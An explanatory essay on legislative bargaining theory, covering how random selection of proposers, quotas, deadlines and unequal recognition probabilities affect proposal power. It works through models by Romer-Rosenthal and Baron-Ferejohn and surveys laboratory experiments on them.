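# Random selection of proposers in legislative bargaining as a limit on proposal power

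## What is proposal power, and what would choosing the proposer at random change?

Proposal power is the extra benefit that a member of a group gets from deciding what the group votes on. It arises wherever one party drafts a proposal and another can only accept or refuse it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) lists examples, including a Congress that sends bills to a President, a prosecutor before a judge or jury, and a salesperson facing a customer. In a committee or a parliament, a majority of the members accepts or refuses the proposal, and the drafter usually has a vote too.

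An obvious way to try to limit a drafter's power is to rotate the role or draw the drafter by lot before each proposal. Students of legislatures call the grant of the right to propose "recognition", after the chair who recognizes a member wanting the floor, and a lottery for it "random recognition". It is hard to say how much such a lottery limits proposal power, so it helps to begin with a single drafter whom nobody can replace.

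### Why a vote does not cancel the right to propose

A voter who faces a single proposal is choosing between that proposal and whatever happens if it fails, which theorists call the reversion point, or fallback. The plan the voter would like best is not on the ballot. So even though a majority can turn down anything it dislikes, the drafter does not have to offer the majority what it wants most.

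Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built a model on this observation. They were concerned with local spending, especially school budgets, where a board or superintendent proposes a sum, residents vote yes or no, and the law sets what the schools get if the proposal fails. The usual theory predicted that majority voting would produce the budget favoured by the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend. That prediction depends on competition, because the median voter's preferred sum beats every other if a rival can always propose it. When a single "agenda setter" has a monopoly on proposals, the median voter can no longer reject other proposals and wait for that sum.

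In a simple example, the budget can be anything from 0 to 100, and everyone prefers budgets closer to their own favourite. The median voter wants 50, the setter wants 80, and the fallback is 30. The fallback is 20 below the median voter's favourite, so the median voter will accept a budget up to 20 above that favourite. The setter proposes 70, which passes because everyone who wants more than 50 prefers it to 30, and the median voter, who is indifferent, supplies the last vote. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes. If they might vote no, the setter could propose 69.) The median voter ends up no better off than with the fallback, although a budget of 50 would have beaten both 30 and 70.

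With a fallback of 10, the median voter would accept any budget up to 90, which is as far above her preferred 50 as 10 is below it. The setter proposes 80, the budget she wants, and it passes. With a fallback of 50, the budget does not change, because the median voter already has her favourite and any increase loses. It does not change from a fallback of 60 or 70 either, because a majority blocks increases and the setter does not want cuts. For any fallback below 50, the setter gets 80, or 100 minus the fallback, whichever is smaller.

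A bad fallback therefore helps whoever writes the proposal. In an example from Romer and Rosenthal, a highway department wants to spend as much as possible on replacing a bridge, and must tear down the old one to build the new one. Three voters decide on the budget by majority. If the old bridge is poor enough, the department can win approval for a budget that all three voters would rather reduce. Two of them vote for it anyway because their only alternative is the old bridge.

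This works even if the setter has no control over the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal describe how Oregon school districts could levy a certain amount without asking the voters. The law calculated that amount by taking the district's 1916 spending and raising it by 6 percent a year. Some districts had a fallback of zero only because of what their predecessors had spent sixty years before. The model implies that those districts should end up with larger school budgets than similar districts with a generous 1916 base, which is roughly the opposite of what one would guess.

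Romer and Rosenthal get this clear result by making some strong assumptions. Their setter knows exactly what each voter will accept, there is one vote, and nobody trades favours. In their main version, the setter wants the largest budget that will pass; the setter with a favourite of 80 comes from a variation in which the group that wants the most spending controls the agenda. The median voter is also not always decisive. In the bridge example, the decisive voter changes with the condition of the old bridge, because those voters do not judge budgets simply by distance from their favourites. Later work has mostly relaxed the assumption about knowledge. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) keeps the rule that a fully informed voter accepts only what lies closer to her favourite than the fallback does, but examines what happens when she is unsure where her favourite lies. A setter who has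 to guess what will pass may do worse than 70, but the outcome still depends on how the offer compares with the fallback.

So far, policies have varied along a single line. When they vary along several dimensions, a setter can lead a majority much further, because a chain of majority votes can generally run from almost any policy to almost any other, as McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*.

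Such a chain works on voters who treat each vote as if it were the last. More careful voters reason by backward induction, working out what would happen in the final vote and using the answer to judge the vote before it. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this does not protect them. Three voters choose among policies w, x, y and z over three rounds. Policy z is in force at the start. The setter likes w best and z least, and may propose one replacement in each round. One majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and a third prefers w to x.

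The outcome can be found by working backward from round three. If x is in force in that round, the setter proposes w and wins. If y is in force, the best she can pass is x. So in round two, with y in force, switching to x leads to w, while keeping y leads to x. A majority prefers w to x, so it votes to switch. In round one, accepting y leads to w by the same route, while refusing it leads only to x, so the same majority accepts y. The setter ends up with w, even though all three voters prefer z, where they began, to w.

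This result applies to a setter with a deadline. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues point out that her power shrinks severely in models where she can keep reopening the question indefinitely. Feld, Grofman and Miller raise an older objection to the whole line of thought in *Limits on Agenda Control*. They argue that majority voting pulls outcomes towards the centre of the policy space, so plausible agendas will probably end near it, even if one designed to manipulate the vote could end anywhere. Even if both points hold, voters still have no say over what they vote on.

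### Four ways to assign the right to propose

A group that wants to limit its drafter's power has roughly four arrangements to choose from. It helps to compare them by what a member knows when voting on the current proposal.

The group can keep one permanent proposer, like Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent. A member who votes no knows that any later proposal will come from the same proposer.

A legislature can pass the right to propose through its members in a fixed order that everyone knows in advance. Something similar happens in parliamentary systems when the party with the most votes gets the first attempt to form a government, the runner-up gets the next, and so on.

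The third arrangement is a lottery with early notice. The group draws each proposer at random but announces the name one round ahead, as a published legislative calendar might. Members voting in one round therefore know who will propose in the next, but not the rest of the sequence.

Last, the group can draw each proposer just before the proposal is made, after any previous one has failed. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn 1989) made this arrangement the standard starting point for the theory. A member voting on one proposal doesn't know whether the next proposer will be another member, the current proposer again, or herself.

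Rotation and the two lotteries can all give everyone the same number of turns in the long run, so they look about equally fair, but they differ in how much people know one round ahead about who will propose. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, measure this by counting the members whom the group can rule out as the next proposer, a number they call one-period predictability. In a group of five, it is four under a permanent proposer, rotation or a lottery with early notice, and zero under a late draw with equal chances. They argue that this number, more than the fairness of the lottery, determines how much the current proposer can take.

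In the budget example, a late draw would give each of the three members, who want 20, 50 and 80, an equal chance of writing the proposal. There is a single vote, and the fallback is 30. If the member who wants 80 is drawn, the budget is 70, as before. If the member who wants 50 is drawn, she proposes 50 and gets it. If the member who wants 20 is drawn, the budget stays at 30 because the other two would vote down a cut. The average outcome is 50, which is what the median voter wants, and she surely prefers this lottery to a permanent setter who delivers 70 every year.

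If the fallback is lowered to 10, the members who want 20, 50 and 80 can each pass their favourite budget if they are drawn to propose. The draw is fair and the average budget is still 50, but the draw does not limit what the winner can get in that vote.

### When a no vote leads to another draw

In that example, the fallback took effect as soon as a proposal failed. Most groups can try again, so a voter instead compares the offer with what she is likely to get in the next round, which theorists call her continuation value.

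Much of the research on this has participants divide a fixed sum of money, which is a simpler task than setting a budget on a line. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested this in an experiment with groups of five. Each participant wrote down a division of $25, a roll of a five-sided die decided which division went to a vote, and three yes votes were enough to pass it. If the vote failed, the sum shrank to $20 and the group started over with a new roll. The researchers concede that real legislatures seldom pick proposers this way. But random selection gives all members the same proposal power before the draw, which makes it a good benchmark for more complicated rules.

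The experiment had no fixed last round, but the logic is easiest to follow with one. Suppose the second vote is final, and everybody gets nothing if it fails. A member offered even a few cents in round two then does better by voting yes, so the proposer can keep nearly all of the $20. Before the roll that picks this proposer, each member has a one-in-five chance at the $20, which is worth $4. That $4 is each member's continuation value in round one. A member who cares only about the money should accept an offer of $5 and refuse an offer of $3. Without a last round the reasoning is more involved, but it leads to the same $4 if members have equal prospects and expect the next proposal to pass.

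The shrinking pot illustrates a discount factor, usually written δ, which is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received a round later. Here δ is 0.8, because $25 now becomes $20 after a delay. In a legislature, δ can reflect members' hurry to bring benefits home before an election, or the risk of losing their seats before the next round. A lower δ makes waiting less attractive, so members are more willing to accept a modest offer.

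The quota, q, is the number of yes votes a proposal needs to pass, including the proposer's own. With q = 3 in a group of five, the proposer has to win over two colleagues and can leave the other two with nothing. The proposer and the two supporters form a minimal winning coalition, a group just large enough to pass the proposal. Under a unanimity rule (q = 5), the proposer could not leave anyone out.

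Finally, the rules must establish whether anyone may alter the proposal before the vote. Under a closed rule, nobody may. If a proposer keeps $15, gives $5 to each of two colleagues and gives nothing to the other two, those two can vote no, but they lose three to two. Under the version of the open rule that Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer used, another member is first drawn at random and can either send the proposal to a vote or propose a different division to run against it. There is a one-half chance of drawing one of the two members who were offered nothing, and either would have good reason to propose a substitute.

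Romer and Rosenthal ended their paper by asking whether competition for the setter's position would bring the outcome back to what the median voter wants or leave part of the monopoly in place, which they could not yet answer. A lottery is about the simplest form such competition could take. In the $25 game, it gives every member an equal expected share of $5 before the first roll, but in Baron and Ferejohn's model the first proposer actually keeps more than half of the money. This raises the question of whether choosing the proposer at random weakens proposal power or only moves it from one member to another.

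## How much can a proposer drawn by lot still keep?

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, drawing the proposer by lot limits her power but doesn't eliminate it. She has to offer other members a share in return for their votes, which a permanent proposer would get for nothing, but under majority rule she needs only some of those votes. How much she keeps depends on the share she must offer for each one.

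### The price of a vote

A group of n members divides one unit of money under a closed rule, with a quota of q and a discount factor of δ. In each round, every member has a 1/n chance of being chosen to propose. There is no last round, and if the group never agrees, everyone gets nothing.

Because there is no last round, the game can't be solved by reasoning backward from the end. Baron and Ferejohn therefore look for a stationary equilibrium, in which members act the same way in equivalent situations, regardless of earlier offers and votes. Every round is then equivalent to the first. Let v be the share a member expects to receive, measured just before a draw. Because all members have the same chances, v is the same for each of them in every round.

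A member's continuation value in today's money is therefore δv, and she accepts that or anything above it.

The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides her own, and δv is enough to win each one. To keep as much as possible, she offers δv to q − 1 colleagues and nothing to the rest, which leaves her 1 − (q − 1)δv.

It remains to find v. With probability 1/n a member is the proposer. If proposers pick their partners at random, she is a partner with probability (q − 1)/n and receives δv. Adding the two gives

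v = (1/n) × [1 − (q − 1)δv] + [(q − 1)/n] × δv = 1/n.

The payments for votes cancel out, because what a member expects to pay as a proposer equals what she expects to receive as a partner. A vote therefore costs δ/n, and the proposer keeps

1 − (q − 1)δ/n.

The share the proposer keeps is always more than the δ/n she could expect if the round failed, so she makes an offer that passes, and the game ends in the first round.

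Under simple majority rule with an odd number of members, the proposer buys (n − 1)/2 votes and keeps a share of 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n). Since (n − 1)/n is below 1 and δ is at most 1, she always keeps more than half. In the $25 experiment described earlier, where δ is 0.8, the model predicts $17 for the proposer and $4 for each of two partners.

More patient members demand larger shares for their votes, so the proposer's share falls as δ rises. Her share also falls as the group grows, but it rises relative to each partner's. With 101 members and a δ of 0.9, she keeps about 0.55 and gives each of her fifty coalition partners about 0.009, so her share is 62 times a partner's. In a group of five with the same δ, it is about three and a half times a partner's.

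### What the quota changes

With five members and a δ of 0.9, the proposer must offer a member 0.18 of the total to win their vote. The quota determines how many members the proposer must offer that share.

| Yes votes needed | Proposer keeps | Each partner gets | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (simple majority) | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 |

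The proposer's 0.64 has three parts. If the first proposal failed, each of the five members could expect 0.18 in present value, or 0.90 in total. Agreeing now avoids a loss of 0.10, and the proposer keeps this saving because her partners get only just enough to vote yes. She also keeps the 0.18 that she could have expected from waiting. These two parts add up to 0.28, which is all she gets under unanimity. Under majority rule she also gets the 0.36 that the two members she leaves out could have expected from another round.

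Under unanimity, the proposer's share exceeds each colleague's by 1 − δ, so her lead disappears as members become very patient. Under majority rule, she keeps a lead even when δ is almost 1. In a group of five, she then keeps about 0.60 and her two partners get about 0.20 each.

In a stationary equilibrium, a permanent proposer keeps the whole unit, even if the quota is raised. A colleague who never proposes can get money only by selling her vote. If the proposer buys it in every round, she receives δv, so her expected payoff v must equal δv. If the proposer buys it only sometimes, v must equal a fraction of δv. When δ is below 1, v must be zero in either case, so her vote is free. Under unanimity the proposer needs four votes instead of two, but these are also free, because a vote has a price in this model only when the voter might be the next proposer.

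Compared with a permanent proposer, then, the lottery takes away 0.36 of the unit under majority rule and 0.72 under unanimity.

A higher quota can also make the division less equal. In *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, Eraslan and Merlo (2017) let the sum depend on who proposes, since some members may design better projects than others. Suppose three members have equal chances of recognition and δ is 0.9. Two of them can each deliver a project worth 1, and the third can deliver one worth 3. Under unanimity, nothing passes without the third member's vote. Waiting for her turn is worth 2.25 to her, which is more than either colleague's entire project, so neither can offer her enough to win her vote. Because the colleagues can't gain anything from their own turns, they will vote for her project without receiving a share, and she eventually collects all 3.

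Under majority rule, the two weaker members can pass a project without the stronger member. Before the first draw, each of them expects a payoff of about 0.39, and she expects about 0.88. The payoffs are more equal but smaller in total, because the group often settles for a project worth 1.

The result depends on the surplus coming from the proposer. In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, Evdokimov (2026) describes an earlier model of his in which the surplus is the sum of what the coalition's members can produce. In that model, a higher quota never makes expected shares less equal if players have equal chances of proposing and equal patience. The table above applies when the surplus is a fixed sum of money, as in most of the experiments.

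### Equal before the draw, unequal after it

Before the draw, each member of the five-person group expects 0.2. Under majority rule, she has a one-in-five chance of proposing and keeping 0.64, worth 0.128, and a two-in-five chance of receiving 0.18 from another proposer, worth 0.072. Under unanimity, she has a one-in-five chance of keeping 0.28 and a four-in-five chance of receiving 0.18, which also come to 0.2. A draw with equal chances therefore fully resolves the concern that some members can expect more than others, whatever the quota.

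After the draw under majority rule, one member has 0.64, two have 0.18 each and two have nothing. Ali and colleagues call this realized distribution "sharply skewed". The lottery prevents any one member from having a standing claim to the large share, but the group can still give someone a large share and leave two members out.

This matters less the more often the group decides. In one majority decision, the standard deviation of a member's share, a common measure of spread, is about 0.23, which is larger than her expected share of 0.2. If the group makes 100 similar decisions with a fresh draw each time, the standard deviation of her average share falls to about 0.023, and her average will be between 0.18 and 0.22 about two times in three. Under unanimity, the standard deviation is only 0.04 in a single decision. Under majority rule, it takes about 34 decisions for the standard deviation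 of her average share to fall that low.

This averaging works only if the decisions are of similar size and the same people take part in all of them. Suppose one of the 100 decisions is worth as much as the other 99 put together. One roll of the die then determines who proposes how to divide half of all the money, and a member who gets nothing from that decision has no realistic way to catch up. A legislator who loses her seat after two sessions may never win a draw at all. A lottery could therefore be a good answer to proposal power for a yearly round of small grants, but for a one-time settlement it is fair mostly in the chances members have before the draw, rather than in what they receive.

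### Almost any division can be an equilibrium

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that members ignore the past. Baron and Ferejohn showed that without it, any division of the money can be an equilibrium outcome if there are at least five members and they are patient enough. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) give the condition that δ lies between (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)) and 1. For five members the lower limit is 0.875, so the example with a δ of 0.9 meets the condition and the $25 game with a δ of 0.8 does not. The limit is 0.75 for seven members and close to one half in a very large legislature.

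The proof uses punishment. Suppose five members have a norm that everyone gets 0.2, whoever proposes. One proposer breaks it by keeping 0.64 and offering 0.18 to each of two colleagues. The two members she left out and one of the two she included then vote no, because they expect the next proposal to give her nothing and split the money among the three who refused. A third of the unit in the next round is worth 0.30 today, which is more than 0.18. A proposer who fails to carry out the punishment becomes the next target, so the threat is credible and nobody breaks the norm.

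The same method can support a norm under which one member gets everything no matter who wins the draw. When members are patient, therefore, the theory allows both a lottery that gives proposers no advantage and one that leaves a permanent winner in place, which makes it very hard to say what a lottery does.

Baron and Kalai (1993) argued that the stationary equilibrium is the most likely because it is the simplest, as Agranov (2020) notes in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, a survey of the field. The class notes add that the punishments require everyone to know the full history of play. That is unrealistic if members discount the future because they might not be re-elected, since their replacements would not know whom to punish. Some of the threats are also weak, because a member may be indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

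Assuming stationarity also gives a single prediction for expected payoffs when the sum is fixed. Evdokimov credits Eraslan (2002) with proving that, for any quota, each member's expected payoff is then the same in every stationary equilibrium, even when members differ in patience or in their chances of recognition. Evdokimov shows that payoffs can differ between equilibria when the surplus depends on who is in the coalition. In one of his examples, a member's participation lowers the surplus. When she passes up her turn to propose more often, the others can expect more, so they demand more for their votes, which gives her more reason to pass.

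The prediction may also change if members learn that they have a deadline. A game with only two rounds gives the same price for a vote, as in the $25 example, but Ali and colleagues cite a result by Norman (2002) that, for most parameter values, a long game with a final round does not converge to the stationary equilibrium.

The argument from memory is more convincing for a parliament with regular turnover than for a committee of five. Members of a small committee can easily remember who tried to exclude them an hour ago, and experiments can show whether they act on that memory.

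### How much proposers take in the laboratory

Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, collected data from published experiments on the majority-rule game through 2018. They included only experiments close to the original model, with a fixed sum, equal prospects and at least two possible rounds. Participants usually played ten or more games and could not identify one another across games. The table shows the average share that proposers asked for in the first round of the sixth to tenth games, when participants could not talk.

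| Group size | δ | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Proposers in groups of five asked for about twice an equal share, so proposers drawn by lot clearly still have proposal power. But they took at least a third less than the model predicts. In groups of three, the averages are close to one half, which is what a proposer would get by sharing equally with one partner. The average for groups of seven is close to one quarter, an equal share among four, although it comes from a single study with 28 participants. These averages include proposals that gave something to everybody, which lowers them.

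In the model, the fraction a proposer gives away should rise in proportion to the discount factor δ, but Baranski and Morton found no detectable effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that proposers work out the smallest share that would win a vote and offer exactly that.

Other predictions of the model were more accurate. About 62 percent of proposals included only as many people as they needed to pass, counting anyone offered less than 5 percent as left out. About 85 percent of proposals passed in the first round, while the model predicts that all of them would.

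Voters also follow the model more closely than proposers do. Fréchette and Vespa (2017) varied δ widely and used some computer-generated proposals, so participants faced a broad range of offers. Agranov reports that about 90 percent of votes fitted the rule of accepting any offer at or above the voter's continuation value.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and proposers elsewhere can behave differently. In *Exclusionary bargaining behavior in 14 countries*, Baranski and Haas (2025) had 1,485 university students play 15 games each in groups of three under majority rule. The share of proposals that gave one member nothing ranged from 19 percent in Austria to 72 percent in China, with a median of 42 percent. Men, right-leaning students and students who did well on a short reasoning test were more likely to leave someone out. The difference by test score faded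 in the last three games, which suggests that lower scorers learned to exclude a member with practice. The differences between countries are harder to explain as mistakes. The game has many equilibria, and Baranski and Haas suggest that shared cultural norms may help people settle on a division that others will accept.

All of the experiments that Baranski and Morton pooled used a random draw to choose the proposer. The results therefore measure how much proposal power remains under a lottery, but they don't show what the same people would have done under a permanent proposer.

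### Why proposers ask for less than the model predicts

Inexperience explains some of the gap. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three. The pot shrank by 10 percent after each failed round, and each student played 15 games for money, under either majority rule or unanimity. In the first game under majority rule, about half of the proposals were equal three-way splits, and only one in five gave somebody nothing. Over the last ten games, more than three-quarters did. But even when proposers left one person out, they offered the other 42 percent on average, while theory predicted they would offer 30 percent and keep 70.

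That may simply have been good judgement. Under majority rule, students rejected 48 percent of offers at the predicted level of 30 or 31 percent, and accepted about 90 percent of offers above it. Suppose a proposer whose proposal fails can still expect 30 percent of the original pot, as in the model. Keeping 70 percent with a 52 percent chance of success is then worth about 51 percent of the pot, while keeping 60 percent with a 90 percent chance is worth about 57 percent. This calculation is rough because the 90 percent covers offers of very different sizes, but it suggests that a selfish proposer could do better by asking for less.

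A proposer whose proposal fails can also lose more than the model predicts. Baranski and Morton found that participants held grudges. In groups of three, members who had not proposed in round one offered the failed proposer an average of 17 percent of the fund in round two, 15 percentage points less than they offered each other. In groups of five, only the members who had voted no punished the proposer.

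This undercuts the assumption behind the stationary equilibrium, and Baranski and Morton conclude that theorists who want to describe real behaviour should drop it. But the grudges explain only part of the gap. After a rejection in a group of three, a member who had not proposed could expect 36 percent of the fund, slightly more than the 33 percent in the model. If δ is 1, the proposer must offer three points more for a vote and can keep 64 percent instead of 67. The average proposer asked for 52. In groups of five, such a member could expect 21 percent instead of 20, which lowers the proposer's share from 60 to 58 percent, but actual proposers asked for 40. The grudges may matter more as a deterrent, because a proposer who knows about them has good reason not to risk a rejection.

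Montero (2007) showed that, in the stationary model, a dislike of inequality can raise the proposer's predicted share rather than lowering it. Voters who hate being worse off than others may accept even less than selfish voters, because they fear that the next proposer will leave them out. Risk aversion has a similar effect. Fairness can explain the data better if people look only at the current round, or if it helps them choose among the many equilibria that depend on past play.

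Nunnari and Zapal (2016) suggested a different error. People who have not just proposed may feel that they are due for a turn, even though each draw is independent. They then overestimate their continuation value and demand a larger share in return for their votes. Baranski and Morton calculate that this could explain equal sharing between two partners in a group of three only if the proposer thought she had almost no chance of being picked again. The error therefore probably does not explain equal sharing by itself, but it could contribute along with others.

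When people can talk, their behavior comes much closer to the model's predictions. In groups of five with a δ of 0.8, the average share that proposers ask for rises from 42 percent without communication to 56 percent with it. Agranov describes the conversations as something like an auction, in which members tell the proposer how little they would accept for a place in the coalition. Legislators talk to each other all the time, so the modest shares in silent experiments are doubtful evidence that a lottery limits proposers' power.

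### What unanimity costs

Under unanimity, the predicted division in Miller and Vanberg's game was 40 percent for the proposer and 30 for each of the others. Nearly all proposers asked for between 31 and 40 percent, but only 11 percent of them asked for the predicted 38 to 40. Almost every proposal gave each member at least 30 percent of the pot, so members lost little by not being drawn as proposer.

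The drawback of unanimity was delay. In the first round, 70 percent of proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 87 percent under majority rule. Part of the gap arises because a proposal is more likely to fail when it needs the consent of two other people instead of one. But Miller and Vanberg also found that individuals were tougher under unanimity, rejecting 64 percent of offers at the predicted level, compared with 48 percent under majority rule.

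Miller and Vanberg think this is because a no vote is safer under unanimity. Under majority rule, someone who refuses 30 percent may get nothing from the next proposer, but under unanimity the next proposer will need her vote too. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's (1962) argument that unanimity protects people from harmful decisions but gives each of them a reason to hold out for more.

In this experiment, that protection cost little. If later rounds failed at the same rate as the first, delay would use up about 4 percent of the pot under unanimity and 1.5 percent under majority rule, a difference of about 18 pence per member out of an expected £6.57. Most people would probably accept that loss in return for being almost certain to get something from the division.

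The waste grows when each delay shrinks the pot more. If the pot halved after each failure and the failure rates stayed the same, unanimity would waste about 18 percent of the pot and majority rule about 7 percent. The failure rates would probably fall somewhat, since people in the pooled majority-rule experiments were more willing to accept an offer when they stood to lose more by rejecting it.

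Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, also found that proposals failed more often in larger groups, under both majority rule and unanimity. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule at both group sizes. They had expected this gap to widen with size, but it did not. The groups had only three or seven members, so this is weak evidence about a parliament of several hundred, where one member could block everything under unanimity.

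Communication helps unanimous groups in a different way from majority groups. In experiments by Agranov and Tergiman (2019), members of unanimous groups talked mostly in public, and mostly about fairness. They reached more equal divisions with less delay than groups that could not talk. Talking carried no penalty in those experiments, but in Merkel and Vanberg (2020), every second of conversation increased the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Unanimous groups then talked for longer than majority groups, and their negotiations broke down more often, especially when a breakdown would give members different amounts.

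## Does a better chance of proposing always pay?

In the lotteries described so far, every member has the same recognition probability, or chance of being drawn to propose. A lottery can also give members different probabilities, and many groups would want it to. A parliament might want a party with forty seats to propose more often than a party with four, and a committee might want to favour its senior members. Each member would seem to benefit from having as high a probability as possible.

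A member who is more likely to be chosen as proposer gets more turns to propose, but other proposers may include her in their coalitions less often. If she is likely to propose in the next round, she has less reason to accept a small share in this one, so others must offer her more to win her vote. Under majority rule, proposers will leave out the members who require the largest shares.

Under unanimity, a member always gains from a better chance of proposing, because no proposal can pass without her vote. If members are also equally patient, each one's expected share equals her probability of being recognized as proposer. Under majority rule, the effect depends on whether the group has a deadline.

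### Bargaining without a deadline

Suppose members A, B and C divide €60 by majority vote. Their chances of proposing are 36, 33 and 31 percent in every round, there is no last round, and they are so patient that δ is almost 1. In the stationary equilibrium, each member expects €20. Whoever proposes keeps €40 and pays €20 to one partner. A proposes most often but is a partner in only 28 percent of games, compared with 34 percent for B and 38 percent for C, which offsets the differences in their chances of proposing.

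In this example, A's vote has to cost the same as the others'. If it cost more, nobody would buy it. She would then earn money only from her own proposals, about €14 on average, and with so little to expect she would sell her vote cheaply. If it cost less, everyone would buy it, so she would expect to earn more than the others and charge more. *Computation of equilibrium values in the Baron and Ferejohn bargaining model* (Kalandrakis, 2014) describes how proposers choose partners at random, with odds that keep the prices equal.

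With three very patient members, a better chance of proposing raises a member's expected share only when it exceeds one half. If the chances are 45, 45 and 10 percent, each member expects €20, because the member with the 10 percent chance is chosen as a partner in 80 percent of games. If the chances are 60, 20 and 20 percent, the most likely proposer expects about €25.70 and the others about €17.15 each.

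So a better chance of proposing may bring nothing, but it does no harm here. Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved for any quota short of unanimity that, if members are equally patient, one with a higher recognition probability never expects less than one with a lower probability. Roughly, if she did expect less, proposers could win her vote with a smaller share than her colleague's. They would then pick her at least as often as her colleague, and since she also proposes more often, she could not end up with less.

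A committee that raises its senior members' chance of proposing by a few percentage points may therefore achieve nothing, at least if its members behave as the model assumes.

### How a deadline can reverse the ranking

Baron and Ferejohn noticed that the result can fail when there are only two rounds. Suppose A, B and C have the same chances as before, but get nothing if the second proposal fails. The last proposer can then keep everything, as in the two-round version of the $25 game. Before that proposer is drawn, A can therefore expect 36 percent of €60, or €21.60, while B can expect €19.80 and C €18.60. To win a member's vote in round one, a proposer must offer that member at least this much.

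Each proposer needs one partner and picks whichever of the other two will accept the smaller share. A and B both choose C, and C chooses B, so nobody chooses A.

| First proposer | Chance | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | €41.40 | €0 | €18.60 |
| B | 33% | €0 | €41.40 | €18.60 |
| C | 31% | €0 | €19.80 | €40.20 |
| Expected payoff | | €14.90 | €19.80 | €25.30 |

The member with the best chance of proposing does worst, and the member with the worst chance does best.

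The two-round deadline fixes the share a proposer must offer A for her vote. That share depends only on her chance of being drawn as proposer in the last round, and it stays large because leaving her out now does not change that chance. Without a deadline, proposers who keep leaving A out also reduce what she can expect from later rounds, so she will accept a smaller and smaller share until someone wants her vote.

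A member who lobbies for a slightly better chance of proposing before a budget deadline could be acting against her own interests. With equal chances, each member expects €20. If A's chance rises just above a third and the others' fall just below it, her expected payoff drops to about €13.35. If the other two have equal chances, A would need a chance of about 46 percent to get back to €20.

### Students who faced the reversal

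Lee and Sethi (2023), in *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 198 students at the University of Amsterdam. Each student played 30 games in groups of three. The computer formed new groups and assigned roles at random before each game, so students had little reason to build a reputation or trade favours across games. At the end, students were paid for one of the 30 games, chosen at random.

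The experiment had four versions. The baseline was the two-round game above. The second kept the first-round chances but changed those in round two to 70, 26 and 4 percent, which made choosing the wrong partner much more costly. The member with the middle chance then had the highest theoretical payoff, €23.84. In the third, if the first proposal failed, the computer played round two by drawing one member and giving that member all €60. In the last, the computer cast everyone's votes and accepted any offer at or above the theoretical price of the vote.

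In three of the four versions, members with a better chance of proposing earned at least as much on average as members with a worse one. The fourth, which had an automated second round, showed part of the predicted reversal. The member with the middle chance earned €22.33 on average, more than the €20.20 earned by the member with the highest chance. But that leaves €17.47 for the member with the lowest chance, who was predicted to earn the most.

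The evidence for even this partial reversal is weak. In a one-sided test, a gap this large between the top two would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The gap was wide in games 11 to 15 (€18.11 against €25.03) but no longer statistically significant by the last five games.

In the second half of the experiment, Lee and Sethi let each student spend up to €1 to improve her odds of getting the role she wanted. In the last five games, 60 to 70 percent of students paid something, and in every version over 70 percent of those who paid chose the role with the highest chance of proposing. They were no less likely to choose it in the version where the middle role earned more. Students who had more often seen this role earn more than the middle one were more likely to pay for it, but many kept paying after seeing evidence that it earned less. They may have misjudged what the role was worth,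 or they may have liked having the right to decide.

### Why proposers chose expensive partners

The prediction depends on proposers choosing the partner who will accept the smaller share. If they do, the member with the highest chance of proposing is in the coalition only when she proposes it, 36 percent of the time, while the member with the lowest chance is always in it. In the experiment, the three members were included at much more similar rates. Some proposals gave everyone a share. Among those that left one person out, about 40 percent in the last five games included the partner expected to require the larger share. In the version with automated voting, more than half did.

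This was partly due to inexperience, since students chose the cheaper partner more often as they played more games. But in an earlier experiment cited by Lee and Sethi (Diermeier and Morton, 2005), with five rounds and nearly equal chances, 49 percent of partner choices went against the theory and players did not improve.

Neither its low cost in the baseline game nor fear of an angry refusal can fully explain the mistake. In that game, a proposer with the middle chance had to choose between votes priced at €18.60 and €21.60, so choosing wrongly cost only €3. But students made the same choice about as often when the prices were €2.40 and €42. Fear of an angry refusal should have disappeared when the computer did the voting.

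A habit of sharing equally could explain more. As in other experiments, students divided the money within their coalitions more evenly than theory predicts. A proposer who intends to give her partner about €30 has no financial reason to prefer a partner who would accept €19 to one who would accept €22. If every proposer split the €60 equally with a partner chosen at random, the three members would expect €20.40, €19.95 and €19.65, so a better chance of proposing would raise a member's expected earnings only slightly.

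Members with a better chance of proposing were also more likely, when they did propose, to choose a partner with a better chance. Lee and Sethi suggest that people may prefer partners in a similar position, or may focus on the percentages because they know nothing else about each other. Some may feel that a member with a higher chance has a stronger claim to a share. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

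### When the odds outweigh the votes

So far, each member has had one vote. In many bodies, some members have more votes than others, or a veto, and the people who design these bodies tend to argue mostly about votes. A theorem in Kalandrakis's *Proposal Rights and Political Power* (2006) suggests that they should give at least as much attention to who proposes.

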